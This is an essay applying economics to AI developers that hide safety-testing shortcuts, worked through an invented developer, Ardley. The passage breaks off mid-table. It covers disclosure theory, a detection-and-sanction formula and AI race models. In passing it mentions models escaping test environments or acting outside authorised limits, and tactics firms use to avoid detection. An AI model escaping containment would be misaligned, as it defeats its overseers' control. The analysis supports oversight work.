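# Exposing AI developers' concealed safety shortcuts after release: what reputation and audits can do

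## What a concealed shortcut is and why it cannot be seen at release

Companies that build large AI models test each new model before they sell access to it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and for ways around the model's safeguards. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a standing statement of how they will test for severe risks and respond to the results. They also release a system card with each particular model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can read the documents and use the finished product, but they can't watch the work. So a developer in a hurry can do less of it than it promised, say nothing, and release a model that looks the same to a buyer as one that had all the promised work. Whether the developer benefits depends on how likely it is to be found out, and how soon.

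### Shortcuts, defects and incidents

A shortcut is safety work that a developer skipped, shortened or weakened below what it had promised or what the law required. A shortcut is concealed if the developer knows about it and does not disclose it. A defect is a flaw in a model or its safeguards. An incident is an event in which a model causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits.

A shortcut sometimes leaves a defect that then causes an incident, but each of the three can also occur alone. A developer can cut its testing in half and, by luck, still release a sound model in which the missing tests would have found nothing. Another developer can run every test it promised and still ship a model whose safeguards fail in a language that none of its testers spoke. That model has a defect without a shortcut, and there is no incident until somebody exploits the defect. A model can also contribute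 to harm when it has no flaw and its developer skipped no safety work. For example, a clerk can type the wrong body weight into a hospital system and get back a dose that is correct for that weight but wrong for the patient.

Other expert services have the same problem. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The toothache therefore does not prove that the dentist skipped anything. Similarly, anyone who counts incidents to find shortcuts will miss developers who took shortcuts but had no incidents, and will accuse some careful ones.

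A shortcut is defined relative to a developer's own promises and the law, so a developer that promised nothing, in a place where the law requires nothing, cannot take a shortcut, however little it tests. The definition also makes vague promises safer for developers than exact ones.

The main kinds are these:

- Shortened testing. The developer planned ten weeks and took four, or it tested an early version of the model and released a later one.
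- Containment or security weaker than claimed. The developer states that its test agents run in a sealed network while its engineers know of an open route to the internet. Or it claims that a handful of employees can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) when several hundred can.
- Commitments dropped without notice. A promise to bring in outside testers is in one version of the safety framework and missing from the next, and no announcement mentions it.
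- Inflated test scores. The developer trains the model on the questions of a safety test, or runs the test thirty times and publishes the best run.
- Incidents kept quiet. A model gets out of its test environment, the developer had undertaken to report such events, and it doesn't.

Only the dropped commitment leaves its main evidence in public, because anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one. Most of the evidence of the other shortcuts is inside the firm.

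### What a buyer can judge

Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns how good they are, an approach Phillip Nelson began in 1970. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which the buyer can judge by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good. In the broad sense that matters for AI safety, a credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

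An AI model has qualities of all these types. Its price, its speed and whether it has a system card are search qualities. How often it gets a customer's routine work wrong, or refuses a harmless request, is closer to an experience quality, because a customer who checks the output will have a fair idea after a month. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, treats reliability and the later cost of errors as harder to judge, because users often observe them only imperfectly even after use.

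Most of what a safety framework covers is a credence quality, meaning that customers cannot check it even after using the model. A bank can send a model a million queries and learn nothing about how well the developer guards the weights against theft, whether it trained on the safety test, or whether it concealed an escape. Rare behaviour is nearly as hard to see. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses, a customer who uses it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen, so that customer's clean record is little evidence that anyone looked for the problem before release. Outside specialists can find more than ordinary customers by deliberately attacking a released model to expose holes in its safeguards, but such a defect does not prove that the developer took a shortcut, because a model can have defects even if its developer did everything it promised.

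Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a case close to the concealed shortcut. A garage's customer cannot observe the repair and pays only if the car runs afterwards. If the garage wants to cheat, it does the small repair and bills for the large one. The car runs, so the customer has no complaint. A developer that charges for a thoroughly tested model and delivers a barely tested one is in the garage's position for as long as the model works properly. If the model needed the missing work, the customer has also suffered what Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment, which means too little work for the problem.

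They also show that competition can keep experts honest at no extra cost if a few conditions hold. One is that either customers can verify what work the expert did, or a liability rule protects them from work that was too cheap to fix the problem. Every earlier model of credence goods that they reviewed had assumed one or the other. Neither helps buyers much when an AI model is released. Buyers cannot verify the testing, and liability, where it exists, applies only after harm has occurred and someone has connected it to the missing work.

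### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can stop all trade in a market, using the example of used cars (a lemon is American slang for a bad car). Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows the quality. At a price *p*, owners sell only the cars worth less than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. This holds at every price, so nobody trades. If buyers and sellers have the same information, trade resumes.

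Akerlof's argument about incentives also applies to AI developers, even though they choose how safe to make their models and his car owners cannot change the quality of the cars they have. When buyers judge by a market average, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provided it. A developer that spends six more weeks on testing bears the whole delay itself, but if the testing somewhat raises trust in AI products generally, its rivals get most of the benefit.

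Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, apply the lemons argument to AI. They argue that a firm that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing cannot charge more for its product, because buyers discount every firm's claims equally. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, who have money at stake and presumably better access to companies than customers do. In the survey, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

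The AI market has not vanished, though, so the lemons model cannot fully explain it. This may be partly because AI buyers don't retreat as Akerlof's buyers do. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, built a small artificial market to test this. Participants worked on three tasks over ten rounds, and in each round could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. Each system had two quality scores, one for its accuracy and one for the data behind it. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only accuracy, and others saw both.

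Participants who saw no scores used the AI systems too little when lemons were few and too much when lemons were common. In the second case they kept delegating even where it hurt their results, and they learned only a little over the rounds. Seeing the accuracy score alone helped enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, although it helped less when lemons dominated the pool. Participants who saw both scores avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, which left them around 20% worse off than delegating everything would have. Accuracy on a task like spotting fake hotel reviews is very different from catastrophic risk. But participants bought many lemons even though they could observe quality after use, which made their problem easier than the one a buyer of AI safety has.

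If people keep buying when they cannot see quality, safety work suffers more than sales. *AI as a Credence Good* models a market in which two firms each choose a low-quality or a high-quality product. The high-quality product makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more, and a firm can pay for a truthful certificate that only some users understand. For some parameter values, the only equilibrium is for both firms to sell low quality, even though customers and firms together would be better off with one high-quality provider. The model is stylised and has no data behind it, but it shows that this outcome can arise without any firm lying if too many buyers cannot understand the certificate.

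### What each party knows on release day

An invented developer, Ardley, promises in its public safety framework to test the finished version of every new model for ten weeks. When a rival is about to release a model, Ardley's management cuts testing to four weeks. The testing team drops the long trials, in which the model works for days with software tools and little supervision, and does not repeat the safeguard tests after a last round of training. In the system card, Ardley lists the tests it ran, with scores but no dates, and says it tested the model extensively and in line with its framework.

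| On release day | Knows | Suspects | Could prove to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardley's testing staff | That ten weeks became four, and who decided it | Perhaps that the long trials would have found something | The cut, if they can show the schedule or the messages about it |
| A rival | How long such trials take in its own laboratory | That Ardley cannot have finished them | Nothing |
| A customer | Price, speed and the published scores | Usually nothing | Nothing about the testing |
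| A regulator | The text of the framework and the system card | Little, unless somebody complains | That Ardley promised ten weeks, but not that it spent four |

Nobody in the table knows whether the model has a defect. Even the people who chose to drop the trials don't know what the trials would have shown. "Ardley knows" also doesn't mean that everyone at the firm knows. Somebody in its sales department has read the same system card as the customer and may believe all of it.

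The rival's suspicion is probably the best informed outside Ardley, but it is very weak evidence because Ardley might have found a faster method or hired more testers. The rival may also have shortened its own schedule for the same competitive reasons and so prefer not to start a public discussion of schedules.

Customers and regulators would learn little more by reading the system card more closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings. Naming an outside tester in the card would not solve this, because developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Ardley could have given an outside firm two of its four weeks and presented this as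 a strength.

A fact is provable here when somebody can support it with evidence that an outsider can show to a customer, a regulator or a court. Dulleck and Kerschbamer make a similar distinction between what a customer can observe and what he can verify. Three kinds of evidence would suffice in Ardley's case: the original test schedule, the time-stamped logs of the computers that ran the tests, and a message in which the head of testing objects to the cut. All three exist on release day, and Ardley holds them all. An employee who remembers the meeting but has none of this evidence knows about the shortcut but can prove little, because Ardley can dispute the employee's account or say that the employee misunderstood a change of method.

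### Why silence gives so little away

There is a respectable argument that none of this should matter much, because a buyer can learn from what a seller leaves out. Economists call this result unravelling, and it goes back to two 1981 papers, one by Paul Milgrom and one by Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*).

In a simple example, four developers have tested their models for ten, eight, six and four weeks, and buyers pay according to how much testing they expect. If all four keep quiet, buyers assume the average, seven weeks. The developer with ten weeks loses by this, so it publishes its number. The average of the silent ones falls to six, so the developer with eight weeks publishes too. The average then falls to five, and the developer with six weeks publishes. Only the four-week developer is still silent, so buyers can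 infer its number. By this argument, Ardley would gain nothing by hiding.

The argument requires disclosure to be verifiable and nearly free, a condition that the economists Hotz and Xiao state in their summary of the two papers. It also requires the law against fraud to be strong enough to keep sellers truthful when they do speak, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains. Neither condition fits AI safety testing well. If Ardley can write "extensively tested" at no risk, a worse firm can copy the ten-week developer's honest claim. Printing an exact false number would be riskier for Ardley, so it has good reason to print no number.

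Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's future earnings. In his model, the manager may have no information, so investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or hiding bad news. This lets firms with bad news stay silent.

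A small worked example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let quality run evenly from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the chance that a firm holds evidence of its own quality. Firms with evidence disclose if their quality is above some cut-off *t* and otherwise stay silent. At the cut-off a firm is indifferent, so *t* must equal the average quality of all silent firms, both the ignorant ones and the ones that are hiding something:

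*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *p* × *t* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*]

The solution is *t* = *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*. If *p* is 1, the cut-off is zero and every firm discloses, as before. If buyers put the chance at 75%, the worst third of the informed firms stay silent, and buyers treat each of them as a firm of quality 0.33, however bad it is. Even at 96%, the worst sixth can still hide their quality.

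This applies better to Ardley's test results than to the length of its testing. Buyers may wonder whether Ardley has any results from multi-day trials, and it has no bad findings from those trials because it never ran them. But buyers have little reason to doubt that Ardley knows how many weeks it spent testing. Ardley can leave that number out because customers who have never read the framework don't notice that it is missing.

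Developers also have good reasons to withhold some information. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. A description of exactly how a safeguard failed, for example, may show people how to break it. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a developer left something out of a system card to protect the public or to protect itself.

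People may also fail to draw the sceptical conclusion when they should. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player decides whether to disclose private information and the other has to act on what arrives. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence when they did not get repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted this fairly accurately, and how much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do. A laboratory game is a weak guide to how a large company buys software, and a professional buyer may be warier than an experimental subject. But AI buyers also lack feedback. A customer who gave Ardley the benefit of the doubt may not learn for years, if ever, that this was a mistake.

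Finally, candour can hurt a developer more than silence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a firm which documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak, and that a documented risk left unaddressed can do the firm more damage than one it never acknowledged. A competitor that says little avoids this exposure. Suppose Ardley had written in its system card that it ran four of the promised ten weeks and left out the long trials. The shortcut would no longer be concealed, and Ardley would have a good answer to any charge of deceiving its customers. But it would also have admitted in print that it broke its own framework, and a plaintiff's lawyer would quote that admission after an incident. Whether disclosure would help or hurt Ardley overall depends on how severely courts and regulators treat concealment compared with the shortcut itself.

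The same calculation applies to Ardley's internal records. If the head of testing objects in writing and management overrules her, her memo is evidence that management knew. A firm worried about this will prefer that she object by telephone, which leaves staff who know about the cut with less evidence to show outsiders.

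## Working out whether hiding a shortcut pays

Ardley's management cut ten weeks of testing to four because it expected to gain from an earlier release. To judge whether that was a good bet, it also has to estimate how much it would lose if the shortcut were exposed. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated offending as a decision of this kind. In his account, the deterrent is roughly the probability of punishment times its size, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100. The timing of exposure also matters for a concealed shortcut, because a developer cares less about money it would lose years after release, and exposure may come too late for anyone to make the developer pay at all.

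### The formula

The test uses five quantities:

- *G* is the gain from the shortcut, in today's money.
- *F* is the sanction, meaning everything that exposure costs the developer in fines, damages and lost business.
- λ is the detection rate, the yearly rate at which such shortcuts come to light.
- μ is the escape rate, the yearly rate at which they go out of reach, for instance because the logs are gone or a legal deadline has passed.
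- *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less the developer cares about a dollar next year than a dollar now.

A detection rate differs slightly from a yearly probability. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of exposure in any one week is about 1%, which compounds to about 39% over a year. A rate can also be above 1, and at 1.1 a year the chance of exposure within the year is about 67%.

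Now take a moment *t* years after release. The chance that the shortcut is still hidden and the developer still within reach is e^(−(λ + μ)*t*). The chance that exposure comes in the next short interval d*t* is then λ d*t*. A sanction that arrives at that moment is worth *F* × e^(−*rt*) to the developer on release day. Multiplying these together and adding up over all future moments gives the expected sanction:

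∫ *F* × λ × e^(−(λ + μ + *r*)*t*) d*t* = *F* × λ/(λ + *r* + μ)

A firm gains by hiding the shortcut when *G* is larger than this. Discounting and escape enter the formula in the same place because a firm that discounts at 10% a year behaves as if it had about a 10% chance each year of escaping for good.

The formula assumes that the rates stay constant, which is probably wrong in detail. Outsiders may look hardest at a model in its first few months, and employees may talk more freely once they have left. The formula also assumes that exposure happens at most once, that it costs the same whenever it happens, and that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a one-in-three chance of losing $1bn as equal to a certain loss of $333m. A firm that a $1bn loss would bankrupt might be more cautious, while one that expects to fail unless it wins the market might be less cautious. Within the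 firm, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch, and who plans to leave in three years, has a private escape rate on top of the firm's.

### Ardley's numbers

All the figures here are invented. Suppose the market is worth $5bn to the winner, and the shortcut raises Ardley's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. *G* is then 10% of $5bn, or $500m. Suppose also that the sanction is $1bn, the detection rate 0.5, the discount rate 0.1 and the escape rate 1. The expected sanction is $1bn × 0.5/1.6, or about $313m, which is less than *G*, so hiding pays.

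| Case | Expected sanction | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $313m | Yes |
| No discounting (*r* = 0) | $333m | Yes |
| No escape (μ = 0) | $833m | No |
| Detection rate of 1.1 instead of 0.5 | $500m | Break-even |
| Sanction of $1.6bn instead of $1bn | $500m | Break-even |

The last two rows come from setting the expected sanction equal to *G*. Solving for the detection rate gives λ = *G*(*r* + μ)/(*F* − *G*), which is 500 × 1.1/500, or 1.1 a year. Solving for the sanction gives *F* = *G*(λ + *r* + μ)/λ, which is 500 × 1.6/0.5, or $1.6bn. If *F* is smaller than *G*, no detection rate solves the equation, because the expected sanction can never exceed *F*. Even certain and immediate exposure won't deter in that case.

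Escape matters much more than discounting because it is faster. At these rates, escape is twice as fast as detection, so Ardley has a one-in-three chance of ever facing the sanction. That alone cuts the expected sanction from $1bn to $333m, and discounting takes off only about $21m more. If nothing ever escaped, a detection rate of 0.1 a year would be enough, so investigators could take ten years on average to find the shortcut. With escape at 1 a year, they have to find it in about eleven months on average.

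A court can also correct for discounting by adding interest to the fine. To correct for developers who escape, it would have to raise the fines on those it catches enough to cover those it doesn't, which is a far bigger adjustment.

The result does not depend much on escape happening at a steady rate. If Ardley's evidence instead stays good for exactly one year and then disappears, the expected sanction is *F* × λ/(λ + *r*) × (1 − e^(−(λ + *r*))), or about $376m, and hiding still pays. Hiding stops paying once the evidence lasts about eighteen months, and if it lasted three years, the expected sanction would be about $696m. So if the evidence is Ardley's own test logs, a rule that made it keep them for three years would be enough to make hiding unprofitable at these figures, without higher fines or more investigators.

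The gain is as uncertain as the rates. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that being first does not always help. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and the market's response, and some business scholars argue that late movers often do better. If the shortcut raised Ardley's chance only to 55%, *G* would be $250m and hiding would not pay even at the starting figures.

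### Careful firms that get punished anyway

The calculation so far assumes that a careful developer faces no sanction. But customers or a court may wrongly blame an incident on a shortcut that never happened. Suppose this happens to careful firms at a rate of 0.2 a year. A careful Ardley then faces an expected sanction of $1bn × 0.2/1.3, or about $154m, compared with $313m for a careless Ardley. Being careful therefore saves it about $159m, less than a third of what the shortcut gains.

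Mistakes at this rate raise the break-even detection rate from 1.1 to about 2.1 a year and the break-even sanction from $1.6bn to about $3.15bn.

Mistaken sanctions also change how much better record-keeping helps. Without mistakes, removing escape raised the expected sanction by about $520m. With 0.2 mistakes a year, it raises the incentive to be careful by only $8m, from $159m to $167m, because a careful firm that stays within reach for ever will probably be wrongly sanctioned at some point too. Keeping records for longer is therefore useful only if they can also be used to clear careful firms. With no escape, the mistake rate has to fall to 0.05 a year before the incentive reaches $500m. That seems achievable if a careful developer can produce time-stamped logs of all ten weeks, but much less so if the only evidence is whether an incident occurred.

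### Two developers with the same choice

Ardley's rival can also cut its testing. Suppose the two firms have equal chances if they behave alike, and a firm that cuts alone gets the 60% chance. Leaving out mistaken sanctions again, with an expected sanction of $313m for any firm that cuts, the payoffs in billions of dollars are these (Ardley's first):

| | Rival does all its testing | Rival cuts |
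|---|---|---|
| Ardley does all its testing | 2.50, 2.50 | 2.00, 2.69 |
| Ardley cuts | 2.69, 2.00 | 2.19, 2.19 |

Ardley earns about $187m more by cutting safety work, whatever its rival does. Cutting gains it $500m of expected market if the rival is careful and prevents a $500m loss if the rival cuts, minus an expected sanction of about $313m in both cases. Cutting is the better choice for both firms whenever the expected sanction is below $500m. Both therefore cut, neither gains an advantage, and each ends up about $313m worse off than if both had done the work.

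A weak sanction is therefore the worst arrangement for the firms. With no sanction, both would cut corners and earn $2.5bn each. They would earn the same with a sanction above $500m, because both would test and never have to pay it. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to want any enforcement to be strong.

Askell and colleagues list conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and two of them correspond to numbers in the table: a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival, and a careful company loses little when its rival does not reciprocate. An expected sanction reduces the gain from exploiting a rival but not the careful company's loss. If Ardley is careful and its rival takes the shortcut, Ardley still loses $500m of expected market, because a fine on the rival does not bring the customers back.

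The table shows a prisoner's dilemma, but some researchers doubt that AI competition is one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the argument for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work) as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects that argument. It objects, among other things, that racers may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second objection is weaker for a concealed shortcut, because a rival can't respond to a shortcut it doesn't know about, although it may well respond to a suspiciously early release.

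Developers acknowledge that a rival's pace affects how much caution they will commit to. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had narrowed its promise to delay a potentially catastrophic model, so that the promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. This is not a concealed shortcut, because Anthropic included it in its published policy, but the condition is the one you would expect from the right-hand column of the table.

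### Detection in models of the AI race

Economists and AI researchers have built many models of developers who trade safety for speed, but most of these models include no inspector. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), for example, each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level, and disaster is the only penalty for carelessness.

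In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race in which unsafe developers can be caught. Safe developers pay a small cost each round and move at normal speed. Unsafe ones pay nothing and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. They may also be found out in any round, in which case they earn nothing for that round. Simulated developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

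In a short race, detection hardly matters. Han and colleagues give an example in which finishing first is worth 10,000, each round is worth 4, the race lasts 100 rounds and unsafe developers move at 1.5 times normal speed. With a 60% risk of a setback and a 50% chance of detection in every round, unsafe development still dominates because the penalty is so small. An unsafe developer needs about 67 rounds, so losing its earnings in every round would take away about 270, less than 3% of the prize. Safe behaviour spreads only if the setback risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the unsafe speed. This threshold is 78% here and does not depend on the detection chance. In a race of a million rounds, the ordinary earnings outweigh the prize, and unsafe development becomes rare once either the detection chance or the setback risk is high enough.

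Han and colleagues assumed a sanction far smaller than the gain, and the formula gives the same answer in that case, so this result isn't evidence that catching developers is useless. A fixed fine that deters shortcuts in a mature market may do nothing when developers think they are close to a decisive prize.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of AI laboratories' haste comes from competing for commercial leadership. In his calibration, three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, and a common limit on the computing power each may spend on research would lengthen it to 69 months. Removing the contest for leadership closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between these two cases if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if that risk is 25%. The shares are smaller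 if he first removes the other cause of haste, that each laboratory ignores most of the danger it creates for the rest. His inputs come from a scenario and his own assumptions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, though its audits could reduce risk by improving safety work. An audit that finds a shortcut raises λ in the formula, but because the accord sets no penalties, any deterrence has to come from lost business or other laws.

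#### Fast discovery can still be too slow

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) assume that unsafe models are discovered about as quickly as one could hope. Two firms can each release a model in period one, or test it privately first and release it in period two. Any release fully reveals by the end of the period whether the model is safe, and a firm with an unsafe model pays for part of the harm. A firm that enters first keeps more than half of the market afterwards. Choi and colleagues find that both firms may still release too early.

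An example with illustrative numbers (not theirs) shows how. Suppose both models are safe or both are unsafe, with a 20% chance of unsafe, and private testing would always reveal which. A safe model earns the whole market's profit of 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs 5 in liability. If both firms release, they split the profit and liability. A firm that releases early alone loses 0.2 on average in period one (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). But if the first mover keeps 80% of the market instead of 50%, releasing early also gains it 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 in period two, which is more than the loss. So each firm releases early. They then share the market equally and each earns 0.3 in total, whereas each would have earned 0.4 if both had tested first.

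Liability above 6.4 would stop this. Between 5.2 and 6.4, each firm releases only if it expects the other to release, and otherwise waits. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

In this model, the market learns within one period whether the product is dangerous. A concealed shortcut can stay hidden for much longer. If firms rush even when the truth comes out that quickly, slower exposure should make the problem worse.

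#### What rivals know about each other

Two of the models seem to give conflicting results about openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. In a race between two teams that each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team has less reason to gamble when it doesn't know where it stands, but cuts safety to stay ahead when it can see a rival close behind.

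*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. When the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is high enough, the firms can restrain each other without a regulator. But if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain the longer the lag is.

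The results differ mostly because of whether anybody can react. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up when a rival stops cooperating, and that threat works better the sooner they notice. Real developers release models repeatedly, which is closer to the second set-up. Both papers also deal with knowledge of capabilities, not of how much safety work a rival did. Still, the lag in Fudenberg and Koh has much the same effect as a low detection rate does for Ardley, since in both cases the firm gains before anyone can respond.

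Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share they spend on speed. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. According to the same article, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. A firm that could secretly break such a commitment would have trouble convincing anyone, so the possibility of concealment harms careful developers even when nobody is cheating.

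#### Buyers who check

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) replace the rival with users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and can pay to check what it did. They find that safe and widely used AI emerges only when the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check at least occasionally.

Checking by users can make safety the more profitable choice. Suppose a developer earns 10 per round from each user over 100 rounds, safety takes 2 of that, and there is no penalty for unsafe development. Safe development then earns 8 a round. Unsafe development earns 10 a round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.1 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. Safety is therefore more profitable if a little more than a fifth of users check. But checking is costly, and once every product is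 safe, each user is better off leaving it to others. As checking declines, unsafe products become more profitable again unless a penalty prevents this.

Checks in this model are accurate, but real customers can learn little about shortcuts from their own checks. Bashir and colleagues also count looking up how regulators audited a system as checking. This kind of check could work for buyers if the audits are good.

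#### An experiment with people

There is little experimental evidence on this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants for a race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a private setback, which applied if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one.

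In a preregistered comparison, the researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups in how often people chose unsafe development. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. But in an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other variables the analysis included.

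This result weakens the case for deterring shortcuts by raising the expected sanction a little at a time. A setback risk of 90% rather than 60% raises the expected loss from always playing unsafe by 50%, yet it made no visible difference, possibly because few players were near their break-even point. In that case, the formula would predict no change either. The setback was also a known chance event rather than the work of an investigator, and the participants were not companies with lawyers and finance departments. However, the finding that people copy an opponent's unsafe move fits the two-firm table, where a careful developer loses most when its rival takes the shortcut.

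### Why not just raise the sanction?

Fleury (2019), summarizing Becker's argument in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, notes that fighting crime is expensive. Raising a fine costs almost nothing by comparison. For Ardley, increasing the sanction from $1bn to $1.6bn has the same effect as more than doubling the detection rate. Taking this reasoning to its limit, by employing hardly any investigators and setting an enormous penalty, would work badly here for several reasons.

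A firm can't lose more than it has, which the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Someone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause has too little reason to take care. If Ardley has $800m to lose, a larger sanction still takes only $800m, and the break-even detection rate rises from 1.1 to about 1.8 a year. If it has less than $500m, no detection rate is high enough to make hiding the shortcut unprofitable.

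The outcome of the race makes this worse. Ardley can pay if it wins the market, but even if it cuts its testing, it has a 40% chance of losing. It may then have little money to take and few customers to drive away. A fine therefore poses the least threat to the developer with the most reason to gamble. If the sanction reaches Ardley only when it wins, the expected sanction falls from $313m to about $188m.

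Higher penalties also make concealment a better investment. Arun Malik showed in 1990 that if offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught, the largest possible fine is not necessarily the best. Suppose Ardley could halve its detection rate for $150m by splitting up the testing team and moving sensitive discussions out of writing. At a sanction of $1bn, this would lower the expected sanction by about $127m, which is less than it costs. At $1.6bn, the sanction that was supposed to make Ardley break even, concealment would save about $204m. Ardley would pay the $150m, face an expected sanction of $296m, and still come out $54m ahead by cutting its tests. The sanction would have to rise to about $1.9bn to prevent this.

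Deleting records sooner would be cheaper still. If that doubled the escape rate from 1 to 2, the break-even sanction would be $2.6bn.

Finally, a larger sanction also harms developers that did nothing wrong. With mistakes at 0.2 a year, care becomes worthwhile only at the $3.15bn sanction, which exposes a careful developer to an expected loss of about $485m from mistakes alone. Some careful developers might with good reason leave the market, and those that stayed would have good reason to fight every investigation. Lowering the mistake rate avoids these problems, but it requires someone who can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

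## Checking what developers publish against what they promised

An outsider with no access to a developer can compare what it promised in its safety framework with what it reports in its system cards. This works best for detecting dropped commitments. For other kinds of shortcut, it usually reveals a gap that only someone inside the firm could explain.

### The procedure

The checker first collects every version of the framework. Developers replace these files, so it is worth saving each one with its date, address and hash (a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters a single character). In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered the frameworks of twelve developers and found nine files that a developer had replaced with a changed text under the same address or version label. Two of the nine changes were material. Fourteen files came from the Internet Archive, which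 keeps old copies of web pages, and Zhu could not retrieve three versions known to have existed. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) similarly tracks the policies of internet platforms.

The next step is to compare consecutive versions line by line and list the commitments. Software can mark every changed word, but a person has to judge which changes matter. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly the developer is bound, what it discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not, because those items only illustrate the rule. A missing commitment may have moved to another document, so the checker should search the developer's other documents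 before calling it removed.

The last step is to take the version in force on a model's release day and match each commitment to the system card. Suppose that Ardley's framework contains these three promises:

| Ardley's promise | What the system card contains | Entry in the checker's list |
|---|---|---|
| Test the finished model for ten weeks | Test scores without dates | Length of testing not shown |
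| Repeat the safeguard tests after the last round of training | Safeguard scores, with no model version | Version tested not shown |
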